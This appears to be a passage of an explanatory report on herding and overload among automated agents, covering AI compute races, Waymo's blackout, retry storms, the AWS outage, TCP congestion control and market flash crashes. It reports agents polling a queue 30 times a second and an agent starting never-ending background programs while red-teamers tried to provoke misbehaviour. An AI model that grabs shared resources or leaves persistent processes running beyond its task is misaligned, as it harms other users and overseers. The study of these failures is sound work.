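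If all five request 4 units, each gets 4. If one raises its request to 8, requests total 24, and that agent receives 5.6 units while the others receive 2.8 each. Under this rule, an agent gets more by requesting more, whatever the others do. But if all five request 8, each receives only 2. This can happen without a shared forecast, because even an agent that predicted the others perfectly would still request 8.

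The researchers varied the prompt, telling the agents to put their own task first, to put avoiding the cuts first, or to pursue both goals without ranking them. They ran each version three times, with five rounds per run. The agents received reports of the allocations and cuts after every round. The cuts were worst when the agents were told to put their own task first, but they occurred with every version. Huang and colleagues say that some agents kept their requests high and left others to reduce theirs.

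This experiment is small and doesn't fully separate selfishness from poor coordination. Even an agent that is trying to avoid the cuts has to work out how much less to request and which other agents will also request less.

### Waymo cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo told the California regulator in a filing that the cars wait until somebody answers. It counted 829 vehicles operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

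The shared resource was the remote staff. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 are on duty at any time for the entire fleet. A small staff can handle an ordinary day because cars run into difficult situations at different times. During the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same problem on the same afternoon, and their shared software made the same cautious choice in each.

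The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but Waymo said that a "concentrated spike" in requests delayed the answers and added to the congestion, according to a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company paused its service at 6 p.m.

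Herding may not be the only reason the cars stopped. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, and a car without a connection would have had to wait even if staff were free. The public accounts don't include the number of cars that stopped for each reason.

### Randomising, diversity and quotas

When agents can't communicate, the simplest remedy is for each to use the resource with a set probability. The right probability depends on the capacity and the number of agents, so whoever sets it has to know both. A lower probability reduces overload but wastes capacity. In the table, halving it for seven agents cuts overload from 32% of rounds to 7%, but units served also fall from 1.54 to 0.92.

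Large groups face a better trade-off between using capacity and overloading it. If 700 independent agents share a capacity of 200 and aim for an average demand of 180, they overload it in only about 4% of rounds. This requires independent choices, which copies of one model may not make on their own. Mori and Johnson found that flipping the model's final decision 15% of the time kept choices more random than relying on temperature, a setting that varies the model's wording. But flipping decisions does little to stop agents from asking too often, since a group that always wants to ask would still ask 85% of the time.

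Rivals also have a reason to ask more often than the rule allows. Suppose that no agent is served during overload and a failed request carries no penalty. If six of the seven agents each ask with probability 2/7, the seventh gets a unit in 45% of rounds by always asking, compared with 13% if it follows the rule.

Diversity helps when it makes agents choose differently. Agents with different names or personalities may still make the same choice, and so may agents from different vendors if their models draw the same conclusion from the same data. Diversity also tends to decline over time. Challet and Zhang's population of clones came from repeatedly copying the best player, and owners who all switch to the highest-scoring model would be doing much the same.

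Quotas work best in the seven-agent case, where taking turns serves two agents in every round without overload. In the compute race, a fixed limit of 4 units per agent would end the cuts. But someone must count the agents and enforce the limits, and a fixed share is wasted whenever its holder doesn't need it. A video agent may also need more computing power than a text agent, and it has an incentive to overstate its needs.

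None of these measures would have helped the cars in San Francisco much. The cars sent their requests at the same time because they all needed help at the same time, and a car stopped in an intersection can't wait its turn. A quota would only have determined which cars waited. Waymo instead changed the software so that cars can handle a large outage without overwhelming the remote staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025). This reduces the demand on the staff but removes some of the human checks.

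## Retries and self-sustaining overload in computer networks

In the examples so far, an overload ended when enough agents stopped making requests. On a computer network, an overload can produce more requests. A program that gets no answer usually sends its request again, which is sensible because most failures are brief. But if the request failed because of overload, the second attempt adds to the load, so more requests fail and more programs try again.

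### How retries multiply

Suppose that each attempt fails with probability p and that a program makes at most r attempts. It always makes the first, makes the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts per request is

1 + p + p² + … + p^(r−1) = (1 − p^r)/(1 − p)

With a limit of three attempts, this cannot exceed 3. But a request often passes through several programs, each with its own retry rule. An agent might call a search tool, which calls a web service, which calls a database. If the database is down and each of the three callers makes three attempts, one request from the agent becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts on the database. The formula still holds, with r = 27, when only the database fails.

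| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts per request, one layer of retries | Attempts per request, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 9.42 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

The extra layers of retries add almost no load until the database is close to total failure, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them. Each program's owner sees only that program's three attempts. A language-model agent can add another, unplanned layer when a tool that has already retried returns an error and the agent decides to call it again.

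### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the formula p is fixed, but in an overload it depends on the load. For example, a server can handle 100 requests a second, normally receives 60, and answers the oldest first. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and make at most three attempts.

If the server stops for three seconds, 180 requests pile up. It answers them all before any client times out, and clears the backlog within five seconds. If it stops for ten seconds, 600 requests arrive, along with 300 retries from clients whose first attempts timed out, leaving nine seconds of work. When the server restarts, it answers requests that nobody is waiting for any more, while newer ones time out in the queue. Every request now fails, so clients send each one three times and 180 arrive every second. The server is fully busy but does nothing useful, even though the original fault is gone and real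 demand never rose above 60 requests a second.

The overload persists because the server uses capacity on expired requests, whose answers are no longer useful. If it could discard those requests without using any capacity, it would still give 100 useful answers a second and would soon catch up despite the retries.

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that continues after its trigger has gone because a feedback loop sustains it. They call a system stable if it recovers from a temporary overload by itself, and vulnerable if it works normally but a trigger can push it into the failed state.

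*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) classes a system as safe if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the largest amplification that the loop can produce. For the server above, this threshold is 100/3, or about 33 requests a second. With 27 attempts per request it would be less than 4, and with no limit on attempts no load would be safe. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the size and length of the trigger, as with the three-second and ten-second stops.

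Operators often run above the boundary on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times the load it can handle, and its answers come too late to refill the cache.

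Researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that seemed to fit the definition of a metastable failure, and they added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. In the Twitter case, long queues filled the memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which reduced capacity, slowed the jobs and lengthened the queues. At least four of 15 major outages over about a decade at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, were metastable. These counts rest on the researchers' judgement because many reports gave few details. Companies also tend to publish reports only on severe failures.

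In a blog review, Brooker (2021) agrees that the problem deserves more attention but thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew of such failures. Predicting them for a particular service is newer. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulators to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. Any such model needs an assumption about how clients retry, which is harder to supply when the clients are language-model agents that decide afresh what to do after each error.

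### The AWS outage of October 2025

A more recent AWS failure began on the night of 19 October 2025, when two automated programs applied plans of different ages to the same record, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through a DNS record, which lists the network addresses behind a name. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for such records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to apply the latest plan to each record in turn. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

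That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one in DynamoDB's record. Its earlier check had been correct but was now out of date. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, which left the record empty and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address in the region began to fail.

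Engineers restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but part of the system did not recover. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers, a claim that expires unless a management program renews it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

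AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the trigger was gone, but the program still made no progress until engineers stepped in. They had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The recovery then overloaded other systems. A backlog of network settings left new virtual computers without working connections. An automatic health checker removed some of them from service when they failed its checks and put them back when they passed. The repeated changes overloaded the checker, which delayed its checks and set off an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after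 it began.

The Planner and Enactors are ordinary software without a language model, but they fit this report's definition of an agent. They had one owner and one purpose, so their failure to coordinate did not come from a conflict of interest. AWS's planned repairs include fixing how the Enactors interact, limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and admitting new work based on queue length. The last two limit what automated programs can do to a shared resource, regardless of their own data.

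### The congestion collapse of 1986

The internet had a similar failure much earlier, and its engineers fixed it without a central controller. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that in October 1986 the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

Computers on the internet send data in small blocks called packets. The receiver acknowledges each packet, and a sender that gets no acknowledgement in time sends the packet again. Deciding how long to wait is difficult because delays become longer and far more variable as a network fills. Jacobson calculates that on a network at 75% of capacity, the time for a packet to go out and its acknowledgement to return can vary by a factor of sixteen. The standard timer could cope with loads of at most 30%. Above that, senders began to retransmit packets that were only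 late, adding useless copies to an already congested network. In one trace of a connection starting up, only 35% of the available bandwidth carried useful data, and the sender transmitted some of the data five times.

Jacobson and Mike Karels changed only the senders' software. New timers accounted for how much delays varied. A sender that had to retransmit waited exponentially longer each time. A new connection started with one packet and added another for each acknowledgement, instead of sending a burst. In a second trace under the same conditions, a connection using this start-up rule wasted no bandwidth on retransmissions.

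Senders also began to treat a missing packet as a sign of congestion. On most paths, fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a lost packet probably meant that a queue had overflowed. After each loss, a sender halved its limit on data in transit. Otherwise, it raised the limit by about one packet per round trip.

The halving follows from how queues grow. Jacobson models the load in each interval as new traffic plus a fraction γ of the load left over from the interval before, including retransmissions:

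L(i) = N + γL(i−1)

If γ is above 1, the load grows exponentially. Senders that cut their traffic by a fixed amount each time will eventually fall behind this growth, whereas repeated halving cuts traffic exponentially. Jacobson concludes that the network stabilizes only if senders cut back at least as fast as the queues grow.

### Why two senders end up with equal shares

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) shows that this combination of small additions and proportional cuts also makes shares fairer. In the paper's model, the network gives every sender the same signal, either "increase" or "decrease". Senders don't know the capacity, the number of other senders or how much the others are sending.

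Suppose two senders have rates x₁ and x₂. Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap x₁ − x₂ unchanged, while cutting both rates in half also cuts the gap in half. After n such cuts, the gap is therefore 1/2ⁿ of its original size, whichever sender started with the higher rate.

Two senders share a capacity of 100 and start at rates of 80 and 20. Each raises its rate by 1 per round and cuts it whenever the total exceeds 100. Their rates change as follows.

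| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cut | 81 | 21 | 60 |
| After it | 40.5 | 10.5 | 30 |
| Before the second cut, 25 rounds later | 65.5 | 35.5 | 30 |
| After it | 32.75 | 17.75 | 15 |
| Before the third cut, 25 rounds later | 57.75 | 42.75 | 15 |
| After it | 28.9 | 21.4 | 7.5 |

Other rules lack this property. If senders raise and lower their rates by fixed amounts, the gap between their rates never closes. If they raise and lower their rates in proportion, a sender with four times its neighbour's rate keeps that ratio. Jacobson had also rejected proportional increases because they would make the network oscillate wildly, since a network is easy to saturate and slow to recover.

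The total keeps moving between about 50 and 100 because the senders only ever receive a signal to send more or less, never one to hold their rate steady. On average, they use about 75% of the capacity.

### What a sender gains by not backing off

Chiu and Jain assume that users cooperate with the system, but their model can also be used to calculate what one sender gains by not cooperating. When senders A and B both follow the rule, each eventually moves between 25 and 50 and averages 37.5. If A stays at 80 and ignores every signal, B moves between about 10 and 20 and averages about 15. A can more than double its share because B still follows the rule.

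A also gains from a less obvious form of cheating. If it cuts its rate by a quarter instead of a half, it averages about 58 and B gets 25. An agent can also gain while obeying the rule on every connection. The rule gives each connection an equal share, so an agent that opens three connections against a rival's one gets three quarters of the traffic. As in the race for compute, each agent does better by taking more, and if all of them ignore the signals, the network collapses from congestion as it did in 1986.

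The network Jacobson describes doesn't record how much each sender uses, so it can't identify a sender that takes more than its share. Chiu and Jain mention an extension in which routers monitor users separately and signal some to slow down while letting others speed up. But a sender that ignores a signal sent to everyone can also ignore one sent only to it. To protect the others, the router would have to drop that sender's excess packets.

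Compliance with congestion control was easier to get in the 1980s. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, it almost certainly helped that few operating systems needed changing and only a small community could change them. Most users complied without having to decide to, because congestion control came with their software.

Most AI agents' traffic also follows this rule, because it runs over connections that use the rule. This controls how quickly packets move along a connection, but the agent or its developer decides how many requests to make and how often to repeat them.

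Exponential waiting doesn't fully solve this even when everyone adopts it. Longer waits reduce the load when a fixed group of agents each wait for an answer before making another request, but they only postpone the retries when new requests keep arriving regardless. In the earlier example, 60 new requests a second with three attempts each still eventually produce 180 attempts a second. Only fewer attempts per request or fewer new requests would lower that figure. Waiting times also need some randomness, because agents that all wait equally long will return together, which is another case of herding.

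### Agents that ask 30 times a second

Anthropic tested what agents do without such a rule. It asked them to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to check whether it would take a job. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

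Anthropic doesn't report which model it used, how many agents took part or how long the run lasted. It also doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood. If the system could have accepted only about 117, the agents wasted many requests but lost no jobs. The run is good evidence that agents will flood a queue, but it doesn't show whether the flood reduced the useful work done, as happens in a metastable failure.

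The agents' behaviour makes sense if the system gives each free place to whichever agent asks first, though Anthropic doesn't describe the allocation rule. If one agent polls once a second and another polls 30 times a second, the faster agent gets about 98% of the places that open at random moments. If the slower agent speeds up to match, each gets half the places, as they would if both polled once a second. But the system then handles 60 requests a second instead of two.

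Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motives. A numbered queue would depend less on these, because an agent that keeps its place in line however often it asks gains nothing by polling faster.

### Agents that answer each other

Agents can also create traffic by replying to one another. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines, and let twenty researchers try to make them misbehave. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

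The February 2026 text of *Agents of Chaos* reports that this lasted nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens. According to a later web version, the agents exchanged messages for about an hour on 8 February and then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. The nine-day figure is therefore unreliable. Even if it were right, the agents would have used fewer than 300 tokens an hour, which would hardly strain a server.

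The exchange stayed small because each message produced one reply. If three agents each answered every message from the other two, each message would produce two replies, and the number of messages would double every round, passing a thousand in the tenth. The number of replies per message corresponds to Jacobson's γ, which is 1 for two agents and 2 for three. A test with only two agents would therefore not show this growth.

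Other parts of the study are more relevant to overload. When a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch the file for staleness, Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and create programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the two running and offered to build a larger version. An instruction to check email and respond when appropriate led to repeated replies to the same messages until the researchers restricted replies to unread mail.

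These are single cases, mostly set up by people trying to cause trouble, and the agents didn't always fail. In a simpler test, Ash checked for recently changed files, waited about three minutes in lengthening intervals, and stopped. The incident that led to the looping tests turned out not to be a loop, because a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The agents' owner had panicked and taken Flux down before anyone discovered this.

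## Price spirals when trading agents react to one another

A market can enter the same kind of loop as an overloaded server, with automatic sales in place of retries. Traders share the market's liquidity, its capacity to absorb trades without a large change in price. On an electronic exchange, liquidity consists mainly of waiting orders, each an offer to buy or sell a certain amount at a certain price. Suppose buyers offer to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.80. An agent that sells 200 shares uses up the two best offers, and the next seller gets only $9.80. New offers normally replace the ones that are used up. But buyers can cancel their offers when the price falls fast, so liquidity can run out just when many agents need it.

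### How sales multiply a fall

Suppose that bad news lowers a price by 1%, and that this triggers automatic sales which lower it by a further g%. If every further fall triggers sales in the same proportion, the next round takes off g²%, the one after that g³%, and so on. For g below 1, the total fall in per cent is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

| g | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25% |
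| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 20% |

If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price falls until the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, breaks g down into its causes:

g = α · π · ε · λ/D

Here α is the share of the market that automated agents manage, π is the fraction of that wealth under a rule that sells as prices fall, and ε is how much the rule sells for each unit of price fall. The last term, λ/D, is how far each unit sold moves the price, and it increases as the market's depth, D, shrinks. At g = 0.4, a 1% shock becomes a fall of 1.67%. Because these quantities multiply, g doubles to 0.8 if twice as much wealth follows the rule or the market becomes half as deep. The same shock then becomes a fall of 5%, even though each agent still follows the rule its owner tested.

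Trading rules that sell when prices fall are older than AI. When share prices crashed in October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion under "portfolio insurance", which used such rules to limit losses.

The formula is too simple for large price falls. In practice, a sale four times as large moves the price only about twice as far, so g shrinks as the selling grows, and this limits many spirals. But wild price swings drive buyers away, which raises g.

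### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. According to their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account at length and also analyses trading records from the market where the fall began. That market trades the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $50,000.

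At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) names the company as Waddell & Reed. The company set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers.

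Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but hold little. The 16 most active accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fast traders soon began to resell, often to each other. These trades added to the volume, and the selling program responded by submitting more orders, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.

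The program therefore had a feedback loop of its own. If each contract it sells changes hands n times within a minute, counting the first sale, then g for this loop is 0.09n, because the program sells 9% of the last minute's volume. If n is 5, volume settles at 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times its ordinary level. If n is 12, volume and sales grow without limit. Nobody has reported the value of n, but the program could not distinguish resales from new demand.

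Other traders profited from price gaps between markets by buying E-minis and selling the corresponding shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, both the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. In the seconds before 2:45:28, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but increased their holdings by only about 200. By then, buyers had orders waiting for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

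At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to rise. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, and the falling prices triggered them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

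### The dispute over the cause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the emphasis on one seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume during the sale. But volume includes a contract each time it changes hands. It is better to compare the sale with the roughly 6,000 contracts that fast traders and market makers were together prepared to hold, which it exceeded by a factor of more than twelve.

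The timing gives a better reason to doubt that the sale alone caused the crash. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the seller finished at 2:51, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes. That was nearly three times as fast as before, yet the price kept recovering. How much harm the sale did evidently depended on how many buyers there were.

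Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, followed the same pattern during it as on the three days before. From second to second, they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, whereas market makers did the opposite. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. In the 2017 version, they draw no causal conclusion from the pattern, because prices and holdings affect each other.

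Others have explained the crash differently. The data company Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, which would make it a less aggressive seller. Two researchers, Menkveld and Yueshen, found that half of its orders were of this type. They also suggest that the usual link between E-mini and share prices may have broken down, which would have kept stock-market buyers out of the E-mini market. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in a statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), that there was "no one culprit" and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. These explanations are partly compatible. As with a metastable failure on a network, a trigger can do great damage to a system that is already vulnerable, and the question of whether the trigger or the vulnerability was the cause may not have a useful answer.

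### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

A circuit breaker halts or limits trading when prices move too far. The E-mini safeguard paused trading for five seconds if a cascade of stop orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about half a per cent. Traders could submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange matched none of them. An auction then set a single reopening price, and normal trading resumed.

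A pause interrupts the spiral because agents have no new price falls to react to, and it gives buyers time to arrive. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses followed by auctions, which would stop traders from racing to act ahead of one another. The Flash Crash is encouraging but limited evidence for pauses, because the price might have turned at 2:45 anyway.

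One objection to halts is that they can cause the selling they are supposed to prevent. US markets halt trading when the main index has fallen 7%. If the index is down 6%, an investor who has to sell that day is safer selling at once, because trading may soon stop, but every such sale brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the spiral formula, g would rise as the price approached the threshold. Software agents might make the effect stronger, since they can all know the threshold and act on it within milliseconds.

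The objection is weaker for a very short pause. An investor loses little by waiting five seconds, and the E-mini trigger was hard to anticipate because it depended on other traders' stop orders. But five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so a short pause relies on other programs to buy.

### Simulated AI agents that sell together

In October 2026, Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage part of people's savings. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and contain no language models. Each agent prefers some shares over others and updates these preferences when its client talks to it. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves. Each agent also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their client's exposure if the portfolio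 has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

Kohli calibrated the model with daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022 and with providers' shares of chatbot use, the largest of which is 80.5%. He also assumed that about half the variation in the models' views is common to all providers, following Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. He had to assume the share of the market that AI agents manage, because large-scale data on their trading don't yet exist.

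In Kohli's simulations, when agents managed 1% of the market, their own trades caused a five-day fall of more than 0.62% only 1% of the time. This threshold, his main measure, rose to 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at 15%. Kohli also simulated older automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. The AI agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as these advisers did, although the estimate at a 5% share is uncertain (1.82, give or take 0.79).

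In the model, large moves in single shares and market-wide falls have different causes. Agents with similar views crowd into the same shares, but they fund these purchases largely by selling other shares, so the market as a whole hardly moves. The whole market falls when the agents' risk checks make them all cut their holdings at the same time. Stronger views increased the largest moves in single shares from 3.9% to 4.85% but left the largest market-wide falls about the same.

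The remedies differ accordingly. The table gives their effect on the main measure when agents manage 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the largest falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Heavy random noise in agents' views | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A cap on agents' trading during heavy flows | −35% (±4) |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% (±6) |
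| Spreading, cap and varied settings combined | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The best single remedy depended on the rule the agents followed. Varied settings worked better for agents that react to volatility, because most of the volatility came from outside and slower selling could not reduce it. Slower selling worked better for agents that react to losses, because their sudden large sales caused further losses.

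Having more providers did reduce the damage when one of them failed. False information caused a 1.05% fall when it reached only the dominant provider's agents, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. But the finding that more providers do not reduce ordinary market-wide falls is partly a result of the model's design, in which an agent's provider affects its views but not its risk rules. Real language models might also choose the risk rules, or decide for themselves to sell everything.

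The spiral in these results is also weaker than one might expect. Even when Kohli gave every agent a risk rule and made price impact proportional to sales, the estimated g reached only 0.06, which adds about 6% to a fall. The agents sold together mostly because they were reacting to the same outside event, which is closer to herding than to a chain reaction.

Kohli also simulated past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but not the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because in those they sold early and bought back before the bottom. These results depend on how other investors behave, which the model represents only by a formula for price impact. Real investors might buy when the agents sell, or sell first because they expect the agents to. The model also uses one-day steps, so it can't reproduce a crash that takes minutes.

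### Whether language models herd

Experiments on herding among language models have had mixed results, partly because researchers define herding differently. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) define it as ignoring one's own information to follow the market. They gave four language models a trading task that 32 finance professionals had done in an earlier study. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what others had done. The models acted on their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored it and traded on others' actions in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models usually traded against the trend.

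Hansen and Lee see this as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But the models they tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old, and small changes to the experiment affected the result. When the researchers explained how to maximise profit, the models copied others more often, though they still tended not to. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, the models rarely made rational choices.

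Agents can also sell together without copying anyone, if they draw the same conclusion from the same news. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were. After controlling for the gap between price and true value, they found that more capable models made more similar decisions. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The sample is small, since all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

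They then put language models into a simulated market alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the true value. In another test, every model read eight comments per round claiming that the reported value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the result partly reflects whether the models follow instructions. The study had no human group for comparison.

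The two studies are compatible. Hansen and Lee's models relied on private hints that differed between traders, while the models in the second study all read the same false comments. The second situation is more worrying for synchronised selling, and ignoring what other traders do doesn't protect against it.

### Official assessments

Financial authorities have mostly warned about this second kind of herding. According to Hansen and Lee, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in a 2024 report that widespread use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that generative AI could lead to herding, concentrate risk and amplify volatility (Treasury & Risk, *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets*, 2025). Kohli cites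 similar warnings from the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund.

AI agents could synchronise their selling. To detect this, a supervisor would need to know how much agents on all platforms are selling, and no single firm has that information. Kohli proposes that platforms combine their totals and add random noise, so that the supervisor sees the overall flow but no client's trades. In his simulation with ten million clients, a trading cap based on the noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on many days when it wasn't needed.

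## What an announced plan can and cannot change

An agent that publishes a plan states what it will do next, whereas pooled trading figures would show a supervisor what agents have already done. Without a plan, the other agents have to guess, usually from past behaviour. In Arthur's bar problem, the bar is either packed or empty when everyone guesses alike. A plan helps only if the others believe it and still have time to act on it. Whether they should believe it depends mostly on what the announcing agent could gain by misleading them.

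### When nobody gains by lying

Suppose two agents each need a server for an hour, and there are two servers, each with room for one job. If both agents pick at random, they collide half the time. If agent A publishes "I will use server 1" and agent B reads this before choosing, B can avoid a collision by picking server 2. A's message is cheap talk, meaning that A gives up nothing to send it and neither agent is bound by it, but B has good reason to believe it.

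Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use two tests to explain why. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. A's message passes, because if A were going to server 2, it wouldn't want B to go there too. A message is self-committing if the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. A's message also passes this test, because B will then be on server 2. The same reasoning applies to drivers choosing a side of the road, except that they want to make the same choice.

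Even here, theory doesn't guarantee that talk will work. If B ignores all messages, A may as well publish nonsense, and if A publishes nonsense, B is right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists when messages don't directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie. But programs don't automatically share a language, and B can't use a plan in a format its software can't read.

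A convention can also coordinate agents, without any messages. For example, a rule could send agents with odd numbers to server 1 and agents with even numbers to server 2. Farrell and Rabin point out that conventions are seldom ideal, because they aren't tailored to the case at hand. Under the odd-even rule, two agents with odd numbers would both go to server 1 while server 2 stood idle.

### Aumann's objection

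An agent can benefit from announcing a plan whether or not it intends to follow it. Suppose two agents can run one large job together or a small job each. The large job fails unless both take part, and a small job goes better when the other agent isn't competing for the machine.

| | B joins the large job | B runs a small job |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the large job | 9 each | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
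| A runs a small job | A gets 8, B gets 0 | 7 each |

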